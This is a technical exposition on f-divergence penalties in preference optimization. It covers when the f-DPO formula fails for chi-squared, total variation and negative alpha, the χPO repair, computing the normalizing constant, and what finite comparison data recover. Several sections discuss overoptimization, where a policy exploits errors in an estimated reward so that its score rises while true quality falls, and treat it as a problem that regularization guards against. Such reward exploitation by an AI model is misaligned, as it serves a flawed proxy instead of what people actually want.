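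## Divergences that fail: total variation, chi-squared and negative alpha

Chi-squared and total variation both have a finite slope at u = 0, so under either penalty the optimal policy can give a response zero probability. The f-DPO formula is wrong for chi-squared only when this happens, but for total variation it can be wrong even when every probability is positive.

### Chi-squared

The generator (u − 1)² has the slope 2(u − 1), a rising straight line, so the slope is invertible. But it equals −2 at u = 0 and can't go lower, so the optimal ratio is zero when (r(y) − λ)/β is below −2. Latham and Moharrami write the optimum as

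π(y) = π_ref(y) [1 + (r(y) − λ)/(2β)]₊,

where [z]₊ is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise.

In the three-response example with β = 0.25, the probabilities sum to one at λ = 0.9:

| Response | π_ref | r | 1 + (r − λ)/(2β) | π | β f′(u) | μ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.50 | 0 | −0.8 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.36 | 0.1 | 0 |
| C | 0.20 | 2 | 3.2 | 0.64 | 1.1 | 0 |

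According to the f-DPO formula, the reward of B exceeds that of A by 0.1 − (−0.5) = 0.6. The true difference is 1, and the missing 0.4 is the positivity multiplier of A. The formula therefore predicts that people prefer B to A in 65% of comparisons, but the true rate is 73%. If the reward of A were −10, the policy and the formula's difference of 0.6 would stay the same, but the true difference would be 11.

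No other policy fits the preferences either. A perfect fit needs 2β(u_B − u_A) = 1 and 2β(u_C − u_B) = 1, so u_B = u_A + 2 and u_C = u_A + 4. The ratios must average 1 under π_ref:

0.5 u_A + 0.3 (u_A + 2) + 0.2 (u_A + 4) = u_A + 1.4 = 1.

This gives u_A = −0.4, which isn't possible for a ratio of probabilities.

With β = 1 the problem disappears. The optimum is (0.325, 0.345, 0.33), the ratios are 0.65, 1.15 and 1.65, and consecutive slopes differ by 1, as the rewards do.

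So whether the formula fails depends on β and the rewards. As long as all probabilities are positive, λ is the average reward under π_ref, here 0.7. The formula is correct if the worst response is at most 2β below that average, which in this example means β ≥ 0.35. Truncating negative values to zero can only raise λ, so any response more than 2β below the average gets zero probability.

This cutoff is strict at the values of β that people use for DPO. With β = 0.1, a response gets zero probability if its reward is 0.2 below average, although people would prefer it to an average response 45% of the time. If the rewards of responses from π_ref follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, the optimal policy for β = 0.1 gives zero probability to responses that make up about 69% of the reference probability.

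### Every negative α

Half the chi-squared divergence is the case α = −1 of the alpha family, and the rest of the negative range behaves similarly. Write a = −α, so that a is positive. The slope is then (u^a − 1)/a, which equals −1/a at u = 0. Latham and Moharrami's formula for this range, in the notation used here, is

π(y) = π_ref(y) [1 + a (r(y) − λ)/β]₊^(1/a).

A response gets zero probability when its reward is at least β/a below λ. The table shows the three-response example with β = 0.5. For α = −1, this value of β gives the same penalty as (u − 1)² with β = 0.25.

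| α | Cutoff below λ | Optimal policy | Reward of B minus reward of A, by the formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (reverse KL) | none | (0.037, 0.163, 0.801) | 1 |
| −0.1 | 5 | (0.027, 0.176, 0.796) | 1 |
| −0.5 | 1 | (0, 0.258, 0.742) | 0.93 |
| −1 | 0.5 | (0, 0.360, 0.640) | 0.60 |
| −2 | 0.25 | (0, 0.485, 0.515) | 0.65 |

The cutoff moves further away as α approaches 0 from below. For any finite set of rewards, the formula is correct once α is close enough to zero, but no negative α makes it correct for all rewards. This is why Pipano and colleagues' test, which requires f′(u) to fall to −∞ as u approaches zero, rules out every negative α.

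For negative α, the implicit reward has a lower limit instead of an upper one, so the preferred response must become more likely. With the generator (u − 1)² and β = 0.1, a 75% preference requires u_w − u_l ≈ 5.5. Even if the rejected response has zero probability, the preferred one must be about 5.5 times as likely as under the reference. Because the ratios average 1, responses with a ratio that high can make up at most 18% of the reference probability.

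### Total variation

With the generator ½ abs(u − 1), the divergence is ½ Σ abs(π(y) − π_ref(y)), the total probability that the policy moves from some responses to others. Each unit moved adds β to the penalty, however far the ratios π(y)/π_ref(y) already are from 1. Moving probability from a response to the best one therefore improves the objective exactly when the reward rises by more than β.

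To prove this, note that any probability taken from a response y gains at most r_max − r(y) in reward, where r_max is the highest reward. Hence

E_π[r] − β D(π‖π_ref) ≤ E_π_ref[r] + Σ_y [π_ref(y) − π(y)]₊ (r_max − r(y) − β).

The right-hand side is largest if we take all the probability from responses with r(y) < r_max − β and none from the others. Giving that probability to the best response achieves equality, so this policy is optimal. (If a response falls short by exactly β, moving any part of its probability is equally good.)

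In the three-response example with β = 1.5, response A's reward is 2 below C's, and A loses all its probability. B's reward is 1 below C's, and B keeps its probability, so the optimal policy is (0, 0.3, 0.7). If β is below 1, C gets all the probability. If β is above 2, the optimal policy is the reference policy.

The policy contains very little information about the rewards. With β = 1.5, the reward of B could be anything between 0.5 and 2 without changing the optimum. With β = 3, the reference policy is optimal whenever all the rewards lie within 3 of each other. All its probabilities are positive, but we still can't recover the rewards, because every ratio is 1, where the generator has no derivative.

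The loss is also useless for training. The slope f′(u) is −½ below u = 1 and ½ above it, so f′ has no inverse, and the margin β f′(u_w) − β f′(u_l) can only be β, 0 or −β. Small changes to the model don't change the margin unless a ratio crosses 1, so the gradient is zero wherever it exists. When training starts from the reference policy, every ratio is 1 and the loss gives no useful direction.

Smoothing the corner would give the loss a gradient, but it wouldn't change the finite slope at u = 0, so the smoothed generator would still fail Pipano and colleagues' test. Wang and colleagues say in their conclusion that their method doesn't handle total variation well and that they hope to include it in future work.

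Total variation also gives no protection against a rare response with a wrongly high reward. In the earlier example, a response has reference probability 10⁻³⁰ and a reward 1 higher than all others, with β = 0.1. Total variation gives this response all the probability. Chi-squared multiplies its reference probability by only 1 + 1/0.2 = 6, to 6 × 10⁻³⁰, while reverse KL raises it to about 2 × 10⁻²⁶.

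### But language models never output exact zeros

A softmax model gives every response positive probability, so the chi-squared loss can always be computed for it. But the formula in the loss assumes that the optimal policy also has no zeros, and whether that is true doesn't depend on the model. If the optimal policy does have zeros, a softmax model can only approach it, and minimizing the loss generally leads to a different policy.

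In the example with β = 0.25, with unlimited comparisons between pairs drawn from π_ref, the average f-DPO loss approaches its lowest value as the policy approaches about (0, 0.383, 0.617), whereas the optimum of the penalized reward is (0, 0.36, 0.64). The difference is small, but it depends on which pairs people compare. If nearly all the comparisons are between A and B, the policy approaches (0, 0.6, 0.4). This policy gives B more probability than C, although C has the higher reward, and its penalized reward is 1.15 instead of the optimal 1.27. For a convex generator that passes the test, the mix of pairs wouldn't affect the learned policy with unlimited data, provided every pair appears.

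A policy trained this way maximizes the wrong penalized reward. For instance, the policy (0, 0.6, 0.4) is optimal for the rewards (0, 1, 1).

The gradient has a related weakness. For chi-squared, the factor β u f″(u), which determines how strongly training changes log π(y|x), is 2βu, so it vanishes as u approaches 0. If the probability of a preferred response has fallen to a hundredth of its reference value, the factor is 0.02β, compared with β under reverse KL, so training does little to raise the probability again.

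### The χPO repair

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, keep the chi-squared penalty but add reverse KL to it. The generator of their mixed divergence is

f(u) = ½(u − 1)² + u log u,  with slope f′(u) = u + log u.

The logarithm makes the slope fall to −∞ at zero, so the generator is DPO-inducing. Their method, χPO, uses the loss

−log σ(β(u_w + log u_w) − β(u_l + log u_l)),

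which is the DPO loss with u added to each log u. They also clip the margin to the range from −2R to 2R, where R is the largest possible reward. This prevents very large ratios from dominating the loss, but a pair outside the range contributes no gradient.

As with the Jeffreys divergence, inverting the slope requires the Lambert function W, and the optimum is

π(y) = π_ref(y) W(e^((r(y) − λ)/β)).

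In the three-response example with β = 0.25, the response probabilities are about (0.020, 0.272, 0.708). Response A keeps 2% of the probability, and the f-DPO formula gives the correct reward difference of 1 between B and A.

The weight of the KL term can be any positive number. Huang and colleagues prove the same guarantee for slopes u + γ log u with any γ in (0, 1]. Even a tiny γ can be enough. For example, take γ = 0.01 and β = 0.5, which makes the chi-squared part equal to the penalty in the first table. The policy is almost exactly (0, 0.36, 0.64), but the ratio of A is now about e^(−80) instead of zero. The KL term contributes βγ log u = 0.5 × 0.01 × (−80) = −0.4 to the implicit reward of A, which is the amount missing from the pure chi-squared formula. In principle, the probability of A now depends on how bad A is, but at this γ it is only about 10⁻³⁵.

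For χPO, the factor β u f″(u) is β(1 + u). It stays above β as u falls to 0, so training can still raise the probability of a preferred response that has become unlikely. It also grows with u, unlike the factor for forward KL or Jensen–Shannon. When u_w is above u_l, lowering both log-probabilities by the same small amount therefore reduces the margin and increases the loss.

### Why add chi-squared at all?

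Reverse KL alone would satisfy the positivity condition. Huang and colleagues also include chi-squared to prevent overoptimization, in which a model's score under the estimated reward keeps rising while its true quality falls.

Let e(y) be the error in the estimated reward of a response, after removing the constant that comparisons can't determine. Comparisons between responses from π_ref keep the average of e² under π_ref small. For a new policy π with ratios u, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

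E_π[|e|] = E_π_ref[u |e|] ≤ √(E_π_ref[u²]) · √(E_π_ref[e²]).

The first factor limits how much the error can grow when the policy moves away from the data. Its square, C = E_π_ref[u²], is the policy's coverage coefficient. This coefficient equals 1 plus the chi-squared divergence with generator (u − 1)², so a chi-squared penalty directly penalizes poor coverage.

KL can stay small while coverage becomes very poor. Suppose a policy raises the probability of one response from 0.000001 to 0.01 and scales down the others. Its reverse KL divergence from the reference is only about 0.08, but C is about 101, so the bound on the reward error is ten times as large as under the reference.

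With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, a ratio in the reverse-KL optimum can be as high as e^10, about 22,000, but under the mixed divergence it can't exceed about 8.8. Huang and colleagues show that, in general, the largest ratio under the mixed divergence grows at most in proportion to 1 + R/β, instead of exponentially in R/β. The smallest ratios can still be exponentially small, as in the KL case.

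### The guarantee

Huang and colleagues compare the true expected reward of the trained policy with that of any other policy π*, without subtracting a penalty from either. They assume that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, that both responses in each pair come from π_ref, and that the set of policies the model can represent contains the optimum for the mixed penalty. They also assume that implicit reward differences never exceed some number V. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the trained policy falls short of π* by at most a constant times

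K√C* + βC* + K²/β,  where K = V e^(2R) √(log(N/δ)/n).

Here C* is the coverage coefficient of π*, n is the number of comparisons, and N is the number of policies in the set. (The proof extends to infinite sets.)

The term βC* is the loss from penalizing good policies, and K²/β is the loss from optimizing a wrong reward. The second term stays finite because the chi-squared penalty grows faster than the possible reward error. Ignoring constants, the error under a policy is at most K√C and the penalty is βC. The error minus the penalty is therefore at most K√C − βC, which never exceeds K²/(4β), however far the policy moves from the reference. A KL penalty doesn't give such a bound, because C can grow much faster than KL.

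If β is K/√C*, the bound is proportional to K√C*. The trained policy can then come within ε of any well-covered policy, using a number of comparisons that grows like C*/ε². For DPO, that number depends on the worst coverage among all the policies the model can represent, even if the best policy is well covered. Setting β to K/√C* requires knowing C*, which developers don't know. Setting β in proportion to K removes that requirement, but the bound then grows with C* instead of √C*.

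The guarantee is probably too loose to predict how many comparisons a language model needs. If R is 5, the factor e^(2R) is about 22,000. Huang and colleagues say that this exponential dependence comes from the Bradley–Terry model and appears in all earlier work. Coverage also gets worse quickly as responses get longer, so the bound is informative only for policies close to the reference. If tokens were independent and each contributed a factor of only 1.05 to C*, then C* would be about 4 × 10^10 for a response of 500 tokens.

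The Bradley–Terry assumption is also essential. Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can have a guarantee of this kind if preferences can be arbitrary, for example if people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

### An example where DPO follows the wrong reward

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with an example that has four responses and n comparisons. A safe response has reference probability ½ and reward ½. Two rare responses have probability 1/(2n) each, one with reward 1 and the other with reward 0. The fourth response has the remaining probability and reward 0. The learner knows everything about the rewards except which rare response has reward 1.

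With probability about 13%, neither rare response appears in the data, so the learner must guess and may guess wrong. It can't tell which rare response is good, but it could still match the expected reward of the safe response. The table shows this unlucky case for n = 1,000. The last column is the safe response's true expected reward minus the policy's.

| Policy | Probability of the safe response | Probability of the wrong rare response | Shortfall |
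| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference | 0.500 | 0.0005 | 0.25 |
| DPO, β = 0.05 | 0.043 | 0.957 | 0.48 |
| DPO, β = 0.145 | 0.941 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| χPO, β = 0.05 | 0.994 | 0.005 | 0.003 |

With β = 0.05, DPO does worse than the reference. It also makes every response that appeared in the data less likely, including the safe one, which matches the observation that DPO can lower the probabilities of both preferred and rejected responses. The best β for DPO in this case is about 0.145, and its shortfall there is still roughly ten times that of χPO. A larger β leaves too much probability on the bad common response, while a smaller one puts too much on the wrong rare response.

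The example is unfavorable to DPO by design, because the learner is certain that one rare response is excellent but picks the wrong one. Still, the example shows that χPO's advantage doesn't come only from a poor choice of β for DPO.

### Experiments with χPO

Huang and colleagues tested χPO on summarizing Reddit posts, starting from a fine-tuned version of Pythia-1b, a language model with about one billion parameters. GPT-4o judged whether the summaries beat a baseline. The table gives the win rates in percent, with standard errors over three training runs.

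| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

(An epoch is one pass through the training data.)

At the usual DPO setting, β = 0.05 and one epoch, DPO and χPO perform about equally well. DPO gets much worse with longer training or a smaller β. χPO mostly doesn't, although it loses about eight points between the second and fourth epochs at β = 0.05. The results are therefore better evidence that χPO tolerates poor settings than that it produces a better model at good ones.

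At the same β, χPO also imposes a stronger penalty than DPO. Its generator has f″(1) = 2, compared with 1 for reverse KL, and the gap widens as ratios grow. Huang and colleagues report that the χPO policies stayed much closer to the reference in KL at the same β, so some of the difference may reflect stronger regularization. But the factor of two near the reference can't explain all of it, because after four epochs χPO with β = 0.005 won 51.6% of comparisons, while DPO with a β ten times larger won 38.0%.

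Separating the effect of chi-squared from that of a stronger penalty would require comparing the methods at equal KL from the reference, or tuning β separately for each. Huang and colleagues tested one small model on one dataset and call their experiments preliminary. Pipano and colleagues have since included χPO in their tests of SquaredPO on an 8-billion-parameter model.

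## Computing the normalizing constant when it does not cancel

A penalty that fails the DPO test still has an optimal policy. If we have a reward function and can find λ for a prompt, we can use that policy directly, without a preference loss. The two-branch formula of Latham and Moharrami covers passing and failing penalties alike, provided that f is strictly convex. In one line, it is

π(y) = π_ref(y) ψ((r(y) − λ)/β),

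where ψ(s) = 0 if s ≤ f′(0⁺), and ψ(s) = (f′)⁻¹(s) if s lies between f′(0⁺) and f′(∞).

### Finding λ by bisection

Let S(λ) be the sum of the probabilities that the formula gives. As before, raising λ lowers every positive term and leaves zero terms at zero. Latham and Moharrami prove that S(λ) equals 1 at exactly one λ.

Two easy values enclose the solution. At λ = r_max − βf′(1), no response has (r − λ)/β above f′(1), so every ratio is at most 1 and so is the total. At λ = r_min − βf′(1), every ratio is at least 1. Hence

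r_min − βf′(1) ≤ λ ≤ r_max − βf′(1).

For the forward-KL example with rewards (0, 1, 2) and β = 1, f′(1) = −1 and the interval runs from 1 to 3. Forward KL also requires λ > 2, because f′ has an upper limit, so the search starts between 2 and 3. Each step evaluates the total at the midpoint and keeps the half that contains the solution:

| λ tried | S(λ) | Remaining interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
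| 2.5 | 0.800 | 2 to 2.5 |
| 2.25 | 1.262 | 2.25 to 2.5 |
| 2.375 | 0.962 | 2.25 to 2.375 |
| 2.3125 | 1.085 | 2.3125 to 2.375 |
| 2.34375 | 1.018 | 2.34375 to 2.375 |
| 2.359375 | 0.989 | 2.34375 to 2.359375 |

The solution is 2.3534. Twenty steps would locate it to within a millionth.

For chi-squared with generator (u − 1)², we can compute λ without bisection by adding responses one at a time, from highest reward to lowest. If the responses added so far have total reference probability P, and R is the sum of π_ref(y) r(y) over them, then λ = (R − 2β(1 − P))/P for that group. The procedure stops when the next reward is at or below λ − 2β. In the earlier example with β = 0.25, C alone gives λ = 0, C and B give λ = 0.9, and A's reward is below the cutoff of 0.4.

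### What an error in λ does

If we stop early, at λ = 2.34375, and divide the probabilities by their total of 1.018, the result is proportional to π_ref/(2.34375 − r), so it is exactly the forward-KL optimum for β = 1/1.018 ≈ 0.982.

Throughout the alpha family, rescaling a policy whose total is S likewise gives the exact optimum for a penalty weight of β/S^α. This weight is βS for half the chi-squared divergence (α = −1) and β for reverse KL (α = 0), so the error has no effect for reverse KL. A small error in λ is therefore harmless for these penalties, since developers choose β by trial and error anyway, but a large error is not, which is why the 1/Z formula did so badly earlier. For Jensen–Shannon, rescaling generally gives a policy that isn't optimal for any β.

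### Estimating λ from reference samples

With a language model, S(λ) is a sum over every possible response. But it is also an average under the reference policy, S(λ) = E_π_ref[ψ((r − λ)/β)], so we can sample N responses from π_ref, score them and solve

(1/N) Σ_i ψ((r(y_i) − λ)/β) = 1.

The same bisection works, with the bracket using the smallest and largest sampled rewards. The reference policy is frozen, so one batch of samples per prompt can serve throughout training.

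The number of samples needed depends on the penalty. At the true λ, the average of the ratio u over N samples has standard deviation √((C − 1)/N), where C = E_π_ref[u²] is the coverage coefficient of the optimal policy. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, no ratio exceeds 6 under the chi-squared penalty, so C is at most 6 and 1,000 samples keep the standard deviation at or below about 0.07. Under reverse KL with the same rewards and β, C can reach about 5,500, and the same precision can take over a million samples.

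The estimate can be far worse under forward KL. In the earlier example, one response has reference probability 10⁻³⁰ and reward 1, and all others have reward 0. The true λ is just above 1, but no feasible sample would contain that response, so the estimate of λ would be 0.1. The resulting policy would never return the rare response, although the true optimum returns it about 90% of the time. This error is helpful if the high reward is a mistake.

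### Chi-squared regularization at inference time

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block et al., 2025) applies a chi-squared penalty without training the model. It starts from Best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses from the reference model and returns the one with the highest estimated reward. More draws help at first, but eventually they include responses that the reward model overrates.

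Best-of-N can multiply a response's reference probability by up to N. Suppose an overrated response has reference probability 0.001 and the highest estimated reward. Best-of-N returns it 9.5% of the time for N = 100 and 63% of the time for N = 1,000. The chi-squared optimum with β = 0.1 and rewards between 0 and 1 returns it at most 0.6% of the time, whatever N is.

The InferenceTimePessimism algorithm enforces the penalty by rejection sampling. In its basic form, rejection sampling draws a response from π_ref and accepts it with probability u/M, where M is at least the largest ratio u. Accepted responses follow the policy π_ref · u, and each takes M draws on average, about 6 in this example. If u comes from an estimated λ, rejection sampling normalizes the probabilities automatically, and the result is the chi-squared optimum for a slightly different β.

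The theory assumes that the algorithm can sample responses and look up their estimated rewards and reference probabilities. It measures reward error by ε, the root-mean-square error under π_ref, and compares the algorithm with a policy whose coverage coefficient is C\*. Huang and colleagues prove that when C\* is at least 16, every algorithm falls short of the comparison policy by at least ¼ε√C\* in some case, however much computation it uses. With ε = 0.05 and C\* = 100, this lower bound is 0.125.

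InferenceTimePessimism matches this limit up to constants, and its guarantee doesn't get worse as N grows. Best-of-N matches it only with a well-chosen N and a stricter coverage condition, which bounds the largest ratio instead of the average one.

Huang and colleagues also ran both methods on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, with several reference models. As N grew, the accuracy of Best-of-N rose and then fell, while its estimated reward stayed high. The accuracy of InferenceTimePessimism didn't fall in this way. It also reached a higher reward than Best-of-N in several other comparisons, but its more consistent benefit is that N doesn't need tuning.

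### Turning any penalty into reverse KL

Once λ is known, software written for reverse KL can handle other penalties too. Define a new reward from the optimal ratio u:

r̃(y) = β log u = β log ψ((r(y) − λ)/β).

The reverse-KL optimum for r̃ is proportional to π_ref e^(r̃/β) = π_ref u. Since π_ref u already sums to one, it is the optimum of the original problem. For forward KL, r̃ is −β log(λ − r) plus a constant, which is the version from Zhang and Ba mentioned earlier.

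With λ fixed, the slope of r̃ with respect to r is 1/(u f″(u)). Forward KL stretches the gaps between high rewards, while chi-squared compresses them because its slope is 1/(2u). In the three-response example with β = 1, chi-squared turns the rewards (0, 1, 2) into (0, 0.571, 0.932), up to a constant. A response with zero probability gets a transformed reward of −∞, which code would have to replace with a very low number.

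The transformation depends on λ(x), so the same reward can transform to different values for different prompts. The two problems share only their optimum, so if the model can't represent that optimum exactly, training with r̃ and reverse KL may produce a different policy than training with the original penalty.

### Policies built from the f-version of softmax

The formula can also replace the softmax layer that turns a model's scores into probabilities. Labbi, Tiapkin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Softmax and Entropy*, study policies of the form

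π(a) = π_ref(a) ψ(θ(a) − λ),

where θ(a) is an adjustable score for action a and λ makes the probabilities sum to one. They call this map the f-softargmax, following work by Roulet et al. (2025), and compute λ by bisection. Reverse KL gives the ordinary softmax. If f also defines the penalty, the best scores for a single decision are simply the rewards divided by β, plus any constant.

The motivation is that softmax training can get stuck. If two actions have equal reference probabilities and the better one's score is 20 below the other's, softmax gives the better action a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁹. The derivative of that probability with respect to the action's score is about as small, so gradient steps hardly change it. With the alpha family at α = 0.9 (0.1 in the convention of Labbi and colleagues), the probability is about 2% and the derivative is about 0.001, some 500,000 times larger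 than with softmax.

Labbi and colleagues prove upper bounds on the number of samples that policy-gradient training needs in finite decision problems. The bound grows exponentially in some problem parameters for softmax with a KL penalty, but only polynomially for the alpha family with α between 0 and 1. Because these are upper bounds, they do not prove that softmax with a KL penalty needs more samples, although earlier work proved that softmax without a penalty can take exponentially long.

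The proof requires f′(u) to fall to −∞ at zero, the same condition that makes a convex generator DPO-inducing. With a finite slope, an action can reach zero probability, and then a small change in its score has no effect. The proof also requires f itself to stay bounded near zero, which excludes forward KL. (The Jensen–Shannon formula in their table belongs to half the generator they list next to it.)

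An f-softargmax layer in a language model would need one λ per token, found by summing over perhaps 50,000 vocabulary entries, which is computationally feasible. However, the layer corresponds to a penalty on each token's distribution rather than on the distribution of whole responses. For reverse KL the two penalties agree, because the divergence between response distributions equals the expected sum of the token divergences. For other f-divergences they generally differ, so the layer wouldn't produce the response-level optimum studied here.

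Even for reverse KL, the gradient depends on how the penalty is implemented. Zhang and Ba show that the response-level penalty's gradient includes, for each token, the divergence of all later tokens, which the usual token-level loss omits. They recommend the token-level loss for long reasoning tasks.

### Learning online with an explicit optimum

Wu and colleagues use the formula inside a learning loop. In each round their first algorithm does the following:

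1. It draws a prompt and samples two responses, one from the current policy and one from the previous policy.
2. It observes which response people prefer and refits the reward function to all comparisons so far.
3. It adds a bonus to the reward of responses about which the data say little.
4. It solves for λ and takes the optimal policy for the adjusted reward as the next policy.

The central step of the analysis is that a small reward error does even less damage to the policy. If the algorithm optimizes r instead of the true reward r\*, and r is nowhere below r\*, the loss in the penalized objective is at most

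(1/β) · max(h′/h) · E_π[(r\* − r)²],

where h = (f′)⁻¹ and π is the policy for r. The bonus is there to keep r above r\*. After t comparisons the error is typically around 1/√t, so the loss in that round is around 1/t. Over 1,000 rounds these losses add up to about 7.5, whereas losses of 1/√t would add up to about 62.

Hence the bound on total regret after T rounds grows like log T times the eluder dimension, which measures how long new comparisons can keep providing unexpected information about the reward. Wu and colleagues give the log T rate as their main result, but for linear reward functions the eluder dimension also grows like log T, so the full bound is of order (log T)².

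The choice of f enters through the largest value of h′/h. The last column multiplies this value by f″(1) so that the penalties can be compared at equal strength near the reference.

| Penalty | h′/h | h′/h at equal strength |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reverse KL | 1 | 1 |
| Forward KL | u | u |
| Jensen–Shannon | 1 + u | (1 + u)/2 |
| Jeffreys | u/(1 + u) | 2u/(1 + u) |
| (u − 1)² + u log u | 1/(1 + 2u) | 3/(1 + 2u) |

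Wu and colleagues note that the constant is below 1 for the last two penalties and conclude that these have tighter bounds than reverse KL. This is true at equal β, where both penalties are also stronger, but not at equal strength. Because the ratios average 1, some response has u ≥ 1 and some has u ≤ 1, so the largest value in the last column is at least 1 for both penalties.

For forward KL, on the other hand, the bound can be too pessimistic. In the three-response example with β = 1, suppose the estimated reward of C is 2.1 instead of 2. This costs 0.0012 under reverse KL and 0.0010 under forward KL, although the forward-KL constant is nearly three times as large. The bound ignores the fact that a shared error in all rewards does no harm. For small errors δ(y), the loss is about

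(1/2β) Σ_y π_ref(y) h′(y) (δ(y) − δ̄)²,

where h′(y) is the slope of h at (r(y) − λ)/β and δ̄ is the average error with weights proportional to π_ref h′. Under forward KL, C has 86% of the weight, so δ̄ is close to C's own error. Large ratios do serious damage when several responses have them and their errors differ. This could easily happen with a language model, where a rare good answer usually has many paraphrases.

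The second algorithm uses the same weights for exploration. With probability at most one half, it samples both responses in proportion to π_ref h′, which favors responses whose probability changes most when the reward changes. Otherwise it samples one response with these weights multiplied by e^r and the other with them multiplied by e^(−r), in case the current reward estimate is badly wrong. The algorithm doesn't have to compute a bonus. Wu and colleagues prove that its shortfall from the optimum eventually shrinks like 1/T.

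Both algorithms were tested on a synthetic problem with 10 possible responses and linear rewards, and each experiment was repeated five times. The second algorithm did better than the first, and sampling from the current policy was also competitive. The last two penalties in the table gave smaller shortfalls than reverse KL, but if all runs used the same β, this may be because those penalties are stronger.

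Solving for λ in every round is easy with 10 responses. For language models, Wu and colleagues suggest generating the response token by token. Computing the exact probability of each next token would still require averaging h over all possible continuations, so a practical version would need further approximations.

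## What training on a finite set of comparisons recovers

The one-to-one match between rewards and policies assumes that we know how often people prefer each response to every other response. Real datasets contain far less information. For example, TL;DR, a collection of Reddit posts that several DPO experiments use, pairs each post with one preferred and one rejected summary.

In the three-response example with reverse KL and β = 1, if people compare only A and B, but do so many times, the loss fixes only the difference log u_B − log u_A = 1. Any u_A up to 0.76 is possible, with u_B = e · u_A and the remaining probability going to C. The true optimum (0.179, 0.292, 0.529) and the policy (0.025, 0.041, 0.935) both fit the data perfectly.

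If each pair has only a single label, the data don't determine the margin m. The loss −log σ(m) keeps falling as m grows, so no finite margin minimizes it, and the result depends on when training stops.

### The same loss without a penalty outside the data

Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C2-DPO*, found that the DPO loss also follows from a weaker objective, which penalizes only the responses that appear in the data. Pipano and colleagues extended this result to every DPO-inducing generator (their Lemma 1). Let S be the set of responses to a prompt that appear in the dataset. The restricted problem is

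maximize over π:  Σ_y π(y) r(y) − β Σ_{y∈S} π_ref(y) f(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

The reward term still covers all responses, but the penalty covers only S. By the earlier argument about moving probability, every response in S has positive probability at the optimum, and any two of them have equal net gains. Their rewards therefore still differ by β f′(u_w) − β f′(u_l), and the Bradley–Terry model gives the same f-DPO loss.

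The optimal policies can be very different, though. Let r̂ be the highest reward outside S. If f is convex and f′ is invertible, each response in S gets the ratio

u = (f′)⁻¹((r(y) − r̂)/β),

as long as these responses don't use up all the probability. The rest goes to the best response outside S, and all other responses outside S get zero. If the formula would give S a total probability of 1 or more, the responses in S share all the probability among themselves.

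In practice DPO doesn't seem to abandon the reference in this way. Asadi and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B with several values of β and estimated the KL divergence from the reference using 32 sampled responses per test prompt. A larger β still led to a smaller divergence. They suggest that training puts little pressure on the model to change the probabilities of responses very different from those in the data.

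### Why the preferred response can become less likely

DPO often lowers the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected response, an effect called likelihood displacement. Asadi and colleagues explain it with the restricted problem. They prove that if a response in S has a reward no higher than that of some response outside S, its optimal ratio is at most 1/e, or about 0.368. When S contains only two responses, a better one almost certainly exists outside it.

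Pipano and colleagues generalize this to any DPO-inducing f with a unique minimum at some u_min between 0 and 1 (their Lemma 2). Under the same condition, every optimal policy of the restricted problem has u ≤ u_min for that response. If u were larger, lowering it to u_min and giving the freed probability to the best response outside S would reduce the penalty without lowering the reward, so the policy wouldn't be optimal.

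Pipano and colleagues call a generator displacement-resistant if its minimum is at 1 or above. The minimum is at 0.368 for DPO's generator, u log u, at 0.567 for χPO's, and at 1 for SquaredPO's, (log u)²/2. They expect the most displacement from DPO and the least from SquaredPO.

### Moving the minimum without changing the loss

As noted earlier, adding c(u − 1) to f changes neither the divergence nor the f-DPO loss, but it does move the minimum of f, so the minimum's location isn't a property of the divergence. Pipano and colleagues don't discuss this shift or raise the objection that follows. In the conference slides *SquaredPO*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues again call a minimum at 1 or above a necessary condition for mitigating displacement, without mentioning the shift.

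For reverse KL, c = −1 gives the generator u log u − u + 1, which has its minimum at 1. This generator is displacement-resistant, and its f-DPO loss is exactly the DPO loss. Conversely, adding u − 1 to SquaredPO's generator moves its minimum from 1 to 0.567, the same place as χPO's, without changing the SquaredPO loss.

The table lists solutions to the restricted problem for the example where the data contain only A and B. Every row corresponds to the same DPO loss.

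| c | Minimum of f | Optimal policy of the restricted problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.135 | (0.009, 0.015, 0.976) |
| 0 | 0.368 | (0.025, 0.041, 0.935) |
| −1 | 1 | (0.068, 0.110, 0.822) |
| −1.973 | 2.645 | (0.179, 0.292, 0.529) |

The last row is the optimum of the full problem.

The rows differ because the average of c(u − 1) is zero over all responses but generally not over S alone. In the restricted problem, this term adds βc(π(S) − π_ref(S)) to the penalty, where π(S) is the total probability of the responses in S. This has the same effect as lowering the reward of every response in S by βc. Such a change doesn't affect comparisons within S, so the data give no reason to choose one row over another.

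If f is convex, any probabilities for S that match the true reward differences and add up to less than 1 are optimal for some c. For such probabilities, r(y) − β f′(u) equals the same constant λ₀ for every response in S, and the corresponding c is (λ₀ − r̂)/β. So the lemma is correct for each version of the restricted problem, but it can't be used to rank the losses, because each loss belongs to many versions.

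Subtracting f′(1)(u − 1) from a convex f makes it non-negative at every u, so after this shift the penalty over S can't be negative. This also weakens an argument Pipano and colleagues make for dropping convexity, which is that the penalty over S can be negative even for a convex f because Jensen's inequality no longer applies. Wang and colleagues use the same correction to reduce noise when they estimate divergences from samples.

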